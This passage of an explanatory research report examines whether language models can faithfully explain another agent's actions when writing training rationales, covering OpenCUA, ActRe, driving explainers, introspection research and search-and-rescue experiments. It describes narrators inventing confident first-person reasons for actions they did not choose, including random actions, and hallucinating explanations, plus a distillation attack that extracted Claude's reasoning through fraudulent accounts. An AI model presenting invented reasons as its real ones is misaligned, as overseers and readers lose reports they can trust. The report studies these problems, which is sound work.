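# Can a language model truthfully explain another agent's actions, and what happens when its explanations become training data?

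## What are these narrations, and why are they written?

Many agents leave a record of what they did but not why. A person at a computer leaves clicks and keystrokes, a chess engine leaves moves, and a robot leaves motor commands. AI developers now often ask a large language model to write the missing reasons from such records. They then train a new model on the text, or store it for a model to look up while it works.

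In this report, a narration is the text a language model (the narrator) writes to give reasons for an actor's actions. The actor is whatever chose those actions, and the learner is the model that trains on the narrations or retrieves them. The literature also calls narrations rationales, thoughts, annotations or inner monologue. The narrator normally has access to the actor's surroundings and behaviour but not to the process that picked the action, so a narration can be plausible (convincing to a reader) without being faithful (true to what produced the action).

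### One click, from recording to training example

In *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to operate a desktop computer from screenshots. Their annotators carried out tasks on their own machines while a background program recorded their screen, mouse and keyboard activity. One annotator had to open a document, find the first word of its second paragraph, look that word up on Wikipedia and add the description as a footnote. The annotator opened the document, selected the word "Travelers", pressed Ctrl+C and switched to a browser tab with a Google search page.

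The fifth action, a click, appears in the processed data as a screenshot and one line of code, which gives a point about 16% of the way across the screen and 12% of the way down. The software uses a screenshot from before the mouse starts to move, because a cursor already on the target would show the learner where to click.

The narrator, by contrast, is given the action it has to explain. In OpenCUA, the narrator is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which receives the task, the earlier actions, the screenshots and the code for the click. A red marker shows where the mouse landed, and an enlarged patch of the image shows what lies under it. Before the narration is written, a separate call to the same model compares the screen before and after the action, so that the team can leave wrong or redundant steps out of training.

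He, Jin and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use*, used the same Claude model for the same job in a different project. In their prompt, they supply the action and tell the model that it is a computer-use agent whose goal is to "recreate your thought process behind a specific action". They also forbid hindsight and any mention of the red marks.

The OpenCUA narrator generated a long first-person paragraph for the click on the search page. The paragraph includes the fact that the search box contains "gpt" and not the copied word, lists the four finished steps, and gives the next step as "I need to click directly on the search box". It ends with a plan to clear the box and type "Travelers Wikipedia". The annotator had copied the word two steps earlier and may well have meant to paste it. A click on the box fits either plan, so the click alone doesn't show that the annotator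 planned to type.

In the finished training example, the input contains the list of permitted actions, short descriptions of the four earlier steps, the recent screenshots and the task. The target output contains the narrator's paragraph, a one-sentence description of the click, and the line of code. Training makes the learner more likely to produce that whole output, including the paragraph, when given the input.

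### What the learner copies

A policy is whatever maps a situation to an action: a person, a program, a trained network. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, another project on screen-operating agents, write it as π(a | x), the probability of action a in context x, where x bundles together the instruction, the history and the current screenshot. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and the actor's actions in them. Behaviour cloning trains a learner to copy the recorded actions with no explanation attached. It does so by minimising, on average over the recorded steps,

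−log π(a | x)

For the click, this would mean learning to go straight from the screenshot to the coordinates.

Chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer or action. If the training data include a narration c, the target becomes c followed by a, and the quantity to minimise splits in two:

−log π(c, a | x) = −log π(c | x) − log π(a | x, c)

The first term trains the learner to write the narration from the situation alone, and the second trains it to act in keeping with what it has just written. But the narrator was given both the situation x and the action a, and wrote the narration c to suit both. The learner therefore has to write, before it acts, the kind of text that the narrator wrote already knowing the action.

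### Why developers want written reasons

Open datasets for web and mobile agents record many actions but little of the reasoning behind them. In *GUI-Libra*, Yang and colleagues measured how much reasoning text accompanies each step in these datasets. Four of them, with about 230,000 steps in total, contain none. AndroidControl, with 75,000 steps, averages 11 tokens per step (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the largest dataset, with 4 million steps, averages 37. The team's own narrated dataset has 81,000 steps and averages 210 tokens per step.

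Silent recording is also quick, because annotators don't have to stop and explain what they are doing. In a single day, two annotators made all 312 of the recordings that He and colleagues used, spending about three minutes on each.

Developers need these narrations because they now train agents to write reasoning as well as actions. Of the eleven earlier training recipes that *GUI-Libra* compares, eight have the model write some reasoning. *EvoCUA* (2026) formally describes the agent as writing a reasoning trace before each action. Training such an agent requires examples of reasoning followed by action, but a log of clicks records only the actions.

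Wang and colleagues also had a practical reason for adding narrations. When they fine-tuned a model on their recorded actions alone, it completed 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work. It is hard to tell how much of their later improvement came from the narrations, since they changed other parts of the training recipe too.

### The silent actors

The actor need not be a person, and what counts as a true account of its reasons depends on the kind of actor.

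- People. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) starts from ordinary screen recordings, detects each action automatically, and has the narrator write four to eight sentences of first-person monologue in the role of the demonstrator. Where the recording has speech around the action, the narrator gets a transcript of that too.
- Game solvers. A poker solver computes how often to bet, call or fold with each hand. Its output is a table of frequencies, and narration is one way to pass its play on to a language model.
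- Engines. A chess engine such as Stockfish returns a move, a numerical evaluation and the continuation it expects, without a sentence about what the move is for.
- Controllers. In *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026), the narrator receives a household robot's instruction, its camera images and the actions with which it completed the task, and has to justify each step. The prompt rules out sentences of the form "I choose this because" and requires the need to come first and the action after it.
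- Other language models. Some commercial models return a finished answer and keep the reasoning that preceded it hidden.

A person presumably had some thought behind an action that an explanation could recover, even if they could not have put all of it into words. A solver's action comes from a long calculation, which any short English reason can at best summarize.

### Frogger players thinking aloud

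The idea of explaining a program's actions in human-sounding language is older than today's language models. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) worked with a program that played Frogger, the arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. Programs of this type can learn by Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action in each situation and favours the action with the highest estimate. An accurate explanation of a move would be that it "had the highest Q value given this state", but most people would learn nothing from that.

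The team instead tried to explain the program's behaviour as if a human had performed it. Twelve people played the game while thinking aloud, explaining 225 actions. From these explanations the researchers wrote a grammar that could generate many more sentences like them, and they trained a small translation network to turn a game state and an action into a sentence. They then showed 53 adults three robots that behaved identically. One gave these human-style reasons, one announced its moves and one displayed numbers. The robot that gave reasons got the most first-place rankings for satisfaction.

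*Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) replaced the synthetic sentences with players' own explanations. Its version of the game paused for ten seconds after each move while a microphone recorded the player's reason. Sixty players produced just over 2,000 explained moves in sessions of about 36 minutes, so each explained move took roughly a minute of a player's time.

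The researchers built two versions of the narrator. One saw only a seven-by-seven window around the frog, which is all a Q-learning program needs to play well. The other saw the whole board. When 65 people compared the results, 48 had more confidence in the style of the whole-board version and 15 in the other. Readers preferred reasons that could draw on more of the game than a competent program needs to see. This preference measures only how plausible the explanations seemed, and the moves being explained came from human players. Ehsan and colleagues wrote that their rationales need not reveal how the agent really decides. They wanted to help people feel at ease with a machine, and no agent learned from the rationales.

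### ActRe: act first, reason afterwards

In *ReAct Meets ActRe*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained an agent using reasons written after the actions were chosen. They started from ReAct, a widely used format in which a language model writes a reason, takes an action, reads the result and repeats. They wanted their agent to try actions it would not have picked for itself, but a ReAct agent cannot train on an action that has no reason in front of it. To supply the missing reasons, they used ActRe, a prompt that shows a model an action already chosen and asks for the reason.

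1. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, attempts the training tasks in the ReAct format. The team fine-tunes a smaller open model, Mistral-7B, on the successful attempts. This is the first agent.
2. The agent attempts the training tasks. Where it fails, it tries again, and at each step there is an even chance that the program overrides it with an action drawn at random.
3. The program sends any such random action, with the history so far, to GPT-3.5 under the ActRe prompt. GPT-3.5 returns a reason for it.
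4. The program places the reason in front of the action and carries the action out. The history now reads as though the agent had thought of the reason and then acted on it.
5. At the end of the attempt the environment reports success or failure. The team throws away the failed attempts that contain random actions, and sets the successful ones beside the agent's own original failure.
6. Training raises the probability of the successful attempts, reasons included, and counts the original failure against the agent. The new agent returns to step 2.

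The team ran the loop three times after the first agent. In AlfWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the success rate in 134 unfamiliar scenarios rose from 86% for the first agent to 96% after two rounds. In WebShop, a simulated online store, it rose from 45.4% to 49%, compared with 50% for the average person. The paper compares different training objectives and underlying models but doesn't test training without the reasons, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the narrations and how much from finding additional successful attempts to copy.

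ActRe is an unusually clear case of narration because the action in step 2 is drawn at random. No reason for the choice exists, yet GPT-3.5 supplies one every time. Success at the end of the attempt shows that the actions were good enough to finish the task, but not that the reasons were correct. The paper's own WebShop prompt contains a correct action with an incorrect reason. The shopper wants a bright citrus deodorant, and the example rightly clicks on the first product, but the reason it gives describes the first two products as bright citrus, while the listing gives the second as "Ginger Fresh".

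OpenCUA's narration pipeline is a direct extension of ActRe, with a human annotator in place of the random draw.

### Another's action and one's own

This report is about narrators that explain an action that came from somewhere else. When a model writes a chain of thought before answering, or explains its answer afterwards, the same system acts and narrates. There is a large, separate literature on whether those explanations are faithful. The two cases are connected because a learner trained on narrations of another agent's behaviour goes on to produce them as its own reasoning.

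Almost all of these prompts require the first person, so an outsider's guess reads like a memory, and requests for different things produce narrations that look alike. He and colleagues ask for the thought process behind the action. *Learning with Challenges* (2026), a project on phone-operating agents, asks for a thought that a good agent "could have" had before acting, which is a possible reason rather than the actual one. Its narrator sees the screen before and after the action, and a model given a second prompt then writes the user's instruction from the finished trace, so even the goal is written after the fact. In *GUI-Libra*, Yang and colleagues ask the narrator why it would take the action itself, if the action is reasonable, and let it choose a different one if it has good grounds. Of the three, only He and colleagues ask for an answer that the actor's real reasons could contradict.

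In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek of using fraudulent accounts to collect training data from Claude over more than 150,000 exchanges. Some of the prompts asked Claude to "imagine and articulate the internal reasoning behind a completed response", step by step. Anthropic does not say who wrote those responses. If Claude did, the task falls between explaining oneself and explaining another, because Claude would be explaining its own response but, in a new conversation, would have only the finished text to work from.

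## What would make an account of another's action faithful?

"The car braked because a pedestrian was stepping off the kerb" is a claim about a cause. It can be false even if the pedestrian was there and braking was the right thing to do, because the driver may have braked for something else. We can't establish whether the claim is true by asking readers if it makes sense or by checking if a learner drives better after training on it.

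### Faithful, plausible and useful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, also separate plausible from faithful explanations, in their case explanations of language-processing models, but they point out that researchers have no standard definition of faithfulness. A counterfactual definition makes the idea easier to test. Suppose a narration gives r as the reason why an actor took action a in situation x, and write x − r for the same situation without r. The narration is

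- faithful if r was present and π(a | x) is higher than π(a | x − r), so that taking the reason away would have made the action less likely;
- plausible if readers find it convincing;
- useful if a learner, or a person, performs better with it than without it.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test to driving models that write out their reasoning. If a model changes lanes and gives a fallen tree as the reason, it should drive straight on when the tree is removed. The paper distinguishes faithful reasoning from "functional" reasoning, which improves the driving whether or not it reflects how the model picks its actions.

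The counterfactual definition can miss a reason when another reason would have been enough by itself. If a driver would have braked for the pedestrian alone and also for a red light alone, removing either one changes nothing, although both were reasons. The test then has to remove both together. Faithfulness also comes in degrees, since the drop in probability can be large or small. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for a graded measure, because any explanation loses some information about the process it approximates.

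They illustrate the gap between useful and faithful with an imaginary system that highlights parts of a text to explain its answers. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon do better at their task because they trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

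A faithful explanation can also fail to convince or help anyone, as when the Frogger program's move is explained by saying it "had the highest Q value". An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful is dangerous. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the model reasoned. They conclude that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because someone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

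### Explaining a driving network from inside and outside

In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) trained one neural network to drive and another to explain the driving in a sentence. The driving network took in dashboard-camera images and output acceleration and changes of course. They called an explanation introspective if it drew on the driving network's internal state, and a rationalization if it justified the behaviour after the fact.

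The internal state here was the driving network's attention map, a set of weights over regions of the image. The team built three versions of the explainer, all of which received the driving network's commands. The first produced its own attention map independently, so its sentences were rationalizations. The second was penalized in training when its map differed from the driving network's, and the third used the driving network's map directly. In one clip, the driving network attended to the vehicle ahead. The second and third versions, the introspective ones, gave the explanation that the car in front was moving slowly, while the rationalizing version gave "because it's turning to the right".

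Human judges then rated explanations for 250 clips, and an explanation counted as correct if at least two of three judges accepted it. The rationalizations scored 64.0%, and the two introspective versions scored 66.0% and 62.4%, which is five more clips and four fewer. Access to the network's internal state therefore made almost no difference to how correct the explanations seemed.

The training text may be part of the reason. Paid annotators watched recordings of human drivers, imagined themselves as driving instructors, and typed what each driver was doing and why. All three explainers therefore learned to write what an onlooker would write about a human driver. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that nobody could give a true account of what the driving network was "thinking". Even the introspective versions are not guaranteed to be faithful, because a region with a high attention weight may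 have had no effect on the network's commands.

### What the account has to be faithful to

A poker solver adjusts its betting frequencies over many rounds of calculation until neither player could gain much by changing strategy. It has no reasons in words, but a narration can still be faithful to what those frequencies depend on. For example, anyone with the solver can test the claim that it bets because the opponent could hold many weaker hands that would call. They can remove those hands from the opponent's possible holdings and run the solver again. If the betting frequency hardly changes, the claim was false.

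A poker solver sometimes chooses between actions at random, so there is no reason why it took one rather than the other. With a certain hand, it might bet 40% of the time and check the rest. At equilibrium, it mixes like this only when both options have the same expected value. Mixing stops the opponent from exploiting a predictable pattern, but only a random draw decides whether the solver bets or checks on a given occasion. An explanation that justifies one such bet as more profitable than a check is false, even if it reads well.

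For a human driver, the real grounds could mean the driver's thoughts or the process that moved the driver's foot. A driver may see a pedestrian, brake by reflex and only then think about stopping. "I saw her and decided to stop" would then be right about the cause, but the driver didn't decide to brake. Habits and biases that the driver never noticed can also be part of the process.

An account of a language model's action could be faithful to the model's hidden chain of thought or to the computation that produced its answer. Suppose the model solves an algebra problem by trying two methods that fail and then testing whole numbers one by one. A narrator that sees only the problem and the answer may derive the answer in four clean steps, which would be unfaithful to the hidden text. But even an exact copy of that text could be unfaithful to the computation, if the model would have given the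 same answer whatever it had written. The model's developer can check this by altering the hidden text and letting the model continue, whereas an outsider can only alter the question. Foutter and colleagues distinguish mechanistic faithfulness, which the developer's kind of check establishes, from behavioural faithfulness, which can be assessed from finished text.

### Three reasons to brake

There is a general argument that a narrator cannot recover an actor's reasons from a recording alone.

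1. The narrator sees the situation and the action, but not the process that connected them.
2. More than one reason could have led the actor to take that action in that situation.
3. If each of those reasons made the action equally likely, the action is no evidence for one over another.
4. Any preference the narrator has among them must then come from what it believed before it saw the action.
5. So when the narrator names one reason, its choice reflects its own expectations about actors of this kind.

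For example, suppose a car brakes on a city street. The recording shows a pedestrian at the kerb, a traffic light turning amber and a van slowing down ahead. Suppose too that the driver was responding to just one of these, and that whichever it was would have led to braking with probability 0.9. Before seeing the car brake, the narrator gives the pedestrian a 60% chance of being what this driver responds to, the light 30% and the van 10%. Bayes' rule gives the new probability for the pedestrian:

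(0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6

The 0.9 cancels, so the narrator's probabilities don't change. Another narrator that began with 10% for the pedestrian and 60% for the van would blame the van after seeing the same recording. A reader who compared their accounts would learn only about the narrators, not about the driver. A hundred more clips with all three causes present wouldn't help, because the likelihoods would cancel every time.

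Real recordings seldom fit two explanations equally well. A hard stop fits a pedestrian better than a distant traffic light, and the timing of the braking is also evidence. Some narrators also receive more than the situation and the action, such as those in *VideoAgentTrek*, which get a transcript of what the demonstrator said. A narrator that relies on its prior can still be right. If drivers on that street brake for the pedestrian in 60% of such cases, a narrator that always names the pedestrian will be right 60% of the time, but it will be presenting a fact about drivers in general as a fact about one driver.

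### Taking the pedestrian away

Now suppose someone can put the same driver in the same scene without the pedestrian. If the pedestrian was the reason, the probability of braking falls to, say, 0.1. If the reason was the light or the van, it stays at 0.9. The narrator's beliefs now change with the result:

| Possible reason | After the original recording | Pedestrian removed, car drives on | Pedestrian removed, car still brakes |
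|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 60% | 93% | 14% |
| Traffic light | 30% | 5% | 64% |
| Van ahead | 10% | 2% | 21% |

The light remains three times as likely as the van in every column because this test changed neither. Separating the two would require another run with the light on green.

A test like this requires rerunning the actor, which is easy with a solver or a trained network. Foutter and colleagues, for example, used image-editing tools to alter road scenes for driving models. A human driver in an old recording can't be rerun. A large collection of recordings may contain a rough substitute, such as the same driver at the same junction with the pedestrian present and the light green, though other things will differ too. Researchers can also measure simulatability gain, which is how much better an observer predicts a policy's behaviour when given an explanation.

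### What the driver wanted

Removing things from the street can show what the braking depends on but not what the driver was trying to achieve, and many narrations are about goals. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this problem remains even for an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation.

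They divide a person's policy π into two parts, a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number, which is higher the more the person wants it. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all of the person's skill, bias and irrationality. The two parts fit the person's behaviour if p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner fits them together. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. A driver who always brakes for pedestrians could therefore be

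- someone who wants to avoid hitting people and acts on this competently;
- someone who wants to hit people and always picks the worst possible action for that purpose;
- someone who wants nothing and brakes by a fixed rule.

All three drivers brake in exactly the same scenes, so we cannot tell them apart by changing the scene. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness rely on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The drivers are counterexamples to this assumption, since they reason differently but always brake in the same scenes.

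Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the second and third drivers, absurd as they are, if we measure simplicity as Armstrong and Mindermann do, by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward function. The explanation in which the driver wants to hit people is about as simple as the sensible one, because it only adds two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner. The explanation in which the driver wants nothing is close to the simplest possible, since it contains little beyond the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann prove both results for programming languages in which basic operations, such as flipping a sign, take little code.

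They conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible description is longer than the absurd ones. In support, they argue that a full account of someone's biases would need a lot of detail, such as exactly how much an irrelevant number shifts the price that person will pay for chocolate. They also argue that views of what counts as rational differ between cultures, and even within the same person on different occasions.

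People often agree in their judgements of one another. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by assumptions people share about what humans tend to want and how sensibly they pursue it. These "normative assumptions" do not come from observation alone, but Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few of them, with enough data, will be enough to infer the rest. Their theorem does not imply that every goal is equally believable, or that people are usually mistaken about what others want. Nor does it cast doubt on claims about causes in the street, such as the pedestrian. Whether the driver would have braked without the pedestrian is a fact about the driver's policy, which the theorem assumes the observer already knows.

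Armstrong and Mindermann write about reward functions, but a narration that attributes a goal to an agent needs the same kind of assumptions. A language model trained on human writing has probably learned many of them. They are a reasonable basis for guessing why a person braked, a much worse one for explaining a poker solver, and no basis for explaining the random actions in ActRe.

### The siren the camera did not record

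Suppose the driver braked because of a siren, but the recording has no sound. A narrator that considers only what the camera shows will divide its belief between the pedestrian, the light and the van. Unlike the true cause in the earlier example, the siren is not on the narrator's list, so it starts with a probability of zero, and updating by Bayes' rule can't raise it.

Hidden information also causes trouble for a learner that copies the actions. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues explain why in *Shaking the foundations* (2021), using a game in which one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert is told where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trains on records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records leave out what the expert was told. The model learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

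When the model plays the game itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize, because every chosen box in its data did. The correct probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion because the model treats its own choice as evidence of the prize's location, which only the expert knew. In their notation, the model calculates P(prize | a) when it should calculate P(prize | do(a)), where do(a) means that the model set the action itself, without the expert's information.

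The mistake can grow over a series of actions. In another of their examples, a model imitates an expert who picks the best of five slot machines 60% of the time. They ran the deluded version three times for 20 rounds each. In two runs it settled on a wrong machine, and in one of those it played the third machine 19 times although the first was best. When the model treated its past choices as interventions, it mostly played the best machine by the end of all three runs.

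Ortega and colleagues conclude that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions". More recordings of the same kind would not solve the problem, because the expert knew the hidden fact in all of them. The problem shrinks when the recordings contain good clues to that fact, such as footage of other cars pulling over in the siren case.

If a narrator with only the silent video tries to supply the missing reason, it will probably give the learner a false one. Even a true narration, such as "I hear a siren, so I brake", would be a problem for a learner with no microphone. The learner can't tell when the sentence is true, so it can only learn to write it about as often as it appears in similar-looking scenes. It may then brake for a siren it has made up. Ortega and colleagues argue more generally that text a language model has written is an action, and that the model goes wrong if it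 treats that text as evidence about the world. They add that, in the extreme case, retraining a model on a large amount of its own text will only confirm its delusions.

### Asking the driver

The driver may not be able to supply the information an outsider lacks. In their review *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often don't know what caused their own choices and judgements. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had any effect.

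Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own actions by judging what would be a plausible cause, using theories shared across their culture. If so, an outsider should give much the same explanations as the person who acted. They report a test of this by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, in which women read a job applicant's file and judged her on four qualities. The researchers varied five facts, including whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview, so they could calculate how much each fact affected the judgements. The participants then reported how much they thought each fact had influenced them, and observers who had not read the file estimated how much such facts would influence their own judgements.

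| Judgement | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' estimates | Correlation of participants' reports with real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The participants agreed closely with the observers on all four judgements but were accurate only about intelligence. The observers were just as accurate about intelligence, with a correlation of 0.98. So a narrator's account can match what the actor would have said even when both are wrong.

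Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they were paying attention to, sensing and intending, and that this sometimes makes their explanations better than an observer's. For example, a driver who heard a siren can report it. They also admitted that some people in the stockings study may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, replied that the similarity between participants and observers is confounded evidence, because people who did have access to their own reasons would also agree with an observer whose theory happened to be correct. That could explain the result for intelligence, but not the other three, where both groups were wrong. More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stockings study tests whether people know the psychological causes of a decision, not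 whether they are aware of deciding. This distinction may defend introspection, but it doesn't support using self-reports to check narrations, because narrations make claims about causes.

The strongest experimental reply comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Their participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed on nine features, then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers estimated the real weights from the choices. The correlation between a participant's reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films.

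They also showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers' correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Nisbett and Wilson had asked for this comparison, and here the participants did know more than the observers. Participants were worse at reporting how they had combined the features into a decision. Between 35% and 47% described their whole method correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance.

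The two sets of results are compatible because Morris and colleagues told people to pay attention to how they chose, then asked about features that were in plain view and that people would expect to matter. People don't expect the position of a pair of stockings to affect their choice, and they don't notice when it does. So a driver's own account is better evidence than a stranger's of how much the pedestrian and the traffic light each mattered, but it may be no better about an influence the driver never noticed.

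## How well can an outsider recover the reasons?

To grade a narrator's explanations, researchers need to know the actor's real reasons, and people's own accounts don't always supply them. One solution is to program the actor, so that its reasons are known. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) wrote simple programs to control agents in a simulated search-and-rescue mission, then had language models explain the agents' moves. They could then check each explanation against what the agent was really trying to do.

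### Explaining a search-and-rescue team

The mission takes place in a grid of 20 rooms. An engineer can clear rubble, which may hide victims, and a medic can rescue victims once the rubble is gone. The agents follow one of three strategies:

- Rescue: they clear rubble and rescue victims as soon as they find them.
- Search: they explore every room before going back to help anyone.
- Fixed: they ignore rubble and victims and walk a preset route.

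The narrator, GPT-4, never sees the program. Instead it gets a summary of the agent's behaviour, which the team prepares as follows.

1. They train a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the situation, to choose the same actions as the program. The training method, DAgger, also collects situations that the tree gets into when it controls the agent, and records what the original program would do there.
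2. For the move they want explained, they follow the tree from the first question to the action. The questions along this route, with their answers, form the decision path.
3. A template turns the path into text. GPT-4 receives the text with the action, a description of the mission and some worked examples, and writes the explanation.

Suppose an engineer walks east from a room where both the Search and Rescue strategies would send it east. The decision path consists largely of questions about which rooms are still unexplored if the engineer is following Search, but includes questions about rubble if it is following Rescue. The narrator can therefore tell the strategies apart even though the move is the same.

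Zhang and colleagues compared this method with two others. In one, GPT-4 got raw examples, a list of situations with the action the agent took in each. In the other, it got no behaviour data beyond the current observation. A human expert graded 20 explanations of each kind. The table gives the share that identified the agent's strategy. A move is ambiguous if both Rescue and Search would produce it.

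| Strategy and situation | Decision path | Raw examples | No behaviour data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, ambiguous move | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Search, ambiguous move | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Rescue, goal several moves away | 70% | 75% | 25% |
| Search, goal several moves away | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| Fixed route | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the decision path, GPT-4 never identified the Search strategy from an ambiguous move. Such a move favours neither strategy, so GPT-4 defaulted to Rescue, relying on its prior that a rescuer would be carrying out rescues. The same default produced most of its correct answers when the agent was following Rescue.

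The decision path was less helpful for identifying the agent's exact goal. When a Search agent's goal was several moves away, GPT-4 identified the strategy 90% of the time but the goal only 25% of the time. When the agent was one move from its goal, GPT-4 named the goal correctly 70% of the time with the path, compared with 95% with raw examples and 90% with no data.

The comparison may understate how useful raw examples are. In the first version of the study, *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), only five examples fitted into GPT-4's prompt. Newer models accept much longer prompts and might work out the strategy from hundreds of examples.

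The hand-written strategies also suit the method because they are simple rules about rooms, rubble and victims, which a decision tree can copy easily. The method doesn't work on raw images, and nobody has a list of true intentions for a large neural network. Zhang and colleagues accept that a tree may choose the same actions as a policy without deciding in the same way, but they think an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful.

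DAgger also requires an actor that researchers can run in new situations, which rules out people in old recordings. Researchers have to extract those people's criterion from the behaviour they already have. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) does this with human judgements. Its pipeline derives a criterion from people's behaviour, and the language model is only allowed to put that criterion into words. A separate model graded a sample of the resulting rationales and still found imperfections.

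### False statements and correct predictions

*Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) also reports hallucination rates for each strategy, counting explanations with false facts or unfounded assumptions. With the decision path, the rates ranged from 0% to 15%. For the Fixed route, GPT-4 hallucinated in 5% of explanations when given the path, 57% when given raw examples and 30% when given no behaviour data.

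GPT-4 made more false statements when it had real examples of the agent's behaviour than when it had none. Zhang and colleagues found that without examples it claimed less, so it made fewer errors, but its explanations were also less useful. A few examples probably led it to propose a pattern without giving it enough information to find the right one. But when a Search agent's goal was several moves away, the rate of false statements was lower with raw examples (50%) than without (60%).

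The researchers then asked GPT-4 to use its explanation to predict the agent's next action. They expected explanations with more hallucinations to lead to worse predictions, but found no significant correlation. Predictions can be right even when the explanations are wrong. For the Fixed route, GPT-4 predicted 65% of the next moves correctly when given raw examples. It could infer that the agent moved north and south, and that an agent in the northernmost row can't go further north. Yet it never gave the right reason for the next move, and more than half of its explanations contained hallucinations. A cautious explanation, on the other hand, may contain nothing false and still be little help in predicting what the agent will do next.

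The decision path sometimes made predictions worse. When a Rescue agent was about to complete its goal, GPT-4 predicted the following action correctly 40% of the time with the path, 75% with raw examples and 65% with no data. The path covers only the questions behind the current action, so even a true explanation of why the agent cleared the rubble contains little about where it will go next.

### Readers don't catch the errors

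In the 2025 study, 29 people predicted an agent's next move, read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were about 4 times as high with explanations based on the decision path as with no explanation, and about 14 times as high as with explanations based on raw examples. These ratios suggest that explanations based on raw examples left people worse at predicting the agent than no explanation.

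When participants saw both kinds of explanation side by side, they showed no significant preference for the ones that helped them. Some said in interviews that they liked an explanation even though it didn't match the agent's strategy, because it could have been right for a different agent. Participants also marked what they thought were false statements and bad logic, but their marks were not significantly related to the actual hallucinations.

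The earlier study by Zhang and colleagues found that people, like GPT-4, often expected agents to follow Rescue. They wanted to ask follow-up questions mainly when an agent followed Search. People who share a model's assumption are unlikely to notice when it leads to a wrong explanation.

### A lunar lander without its name

GPT-4's assumption about rescuers was a general expectation, but a narrator may also have read about the specific environment during training. Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026) studied how much this matters in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*. They asked three language models why agents had crashed in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task that researchers have used for years.

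For each of the last 50 steps before a crash, the prompt gave the action and eight numbers, including the lander's position, speed and angle. For the disguised version, the researchers removed every mention of "Lunar Lander" and reversed the representation of the lander's state. GPT-5 then scored the explanations of 44 crashes for correctness against human-written explanations.

The disguise made explanations by GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 less correct, although the same judge rated them more concise and more helpful. DeepSeek-R1's explanations became more correct. This would be expected if GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 relied partly on memory while DeepSeek-R1 worked more from the numbers. But the differences were modest, and Suntharamoorthy and colleagues say their disguise may have been too mild to suppress what the models remembered. GPT-5 also graded its own explanations, although one of the researchers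 read all the judged explanations and found the scores mostly reliable.

Prior knowledge can help a narrator. Someone who knows how the lander's engines work should explain a crash better than someone who sees only unlabelled numbers. But a narrator who relies on that knowledge may describe a typical crash instead of the one that happened, as GPT-4 described a typical rescuer.

The study's question was also easier than the one most narrators have to answer. In one example, the lander's angle grows from about 29 to 118 degrees over the last 50 steps, so anyone can check the claim that it tipped over. But the recording doesn't show why the network was firing the main engine as the lander hit the ground, which is a question about the policy.

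### Simulatability gain

Hand-written strategies come with an answer key, but language models and most other actors don't. Researchers can still test whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the actor will do in similar situations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this for language models that explained their own answers. They define

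simulatability gain = A(with) − A(without)

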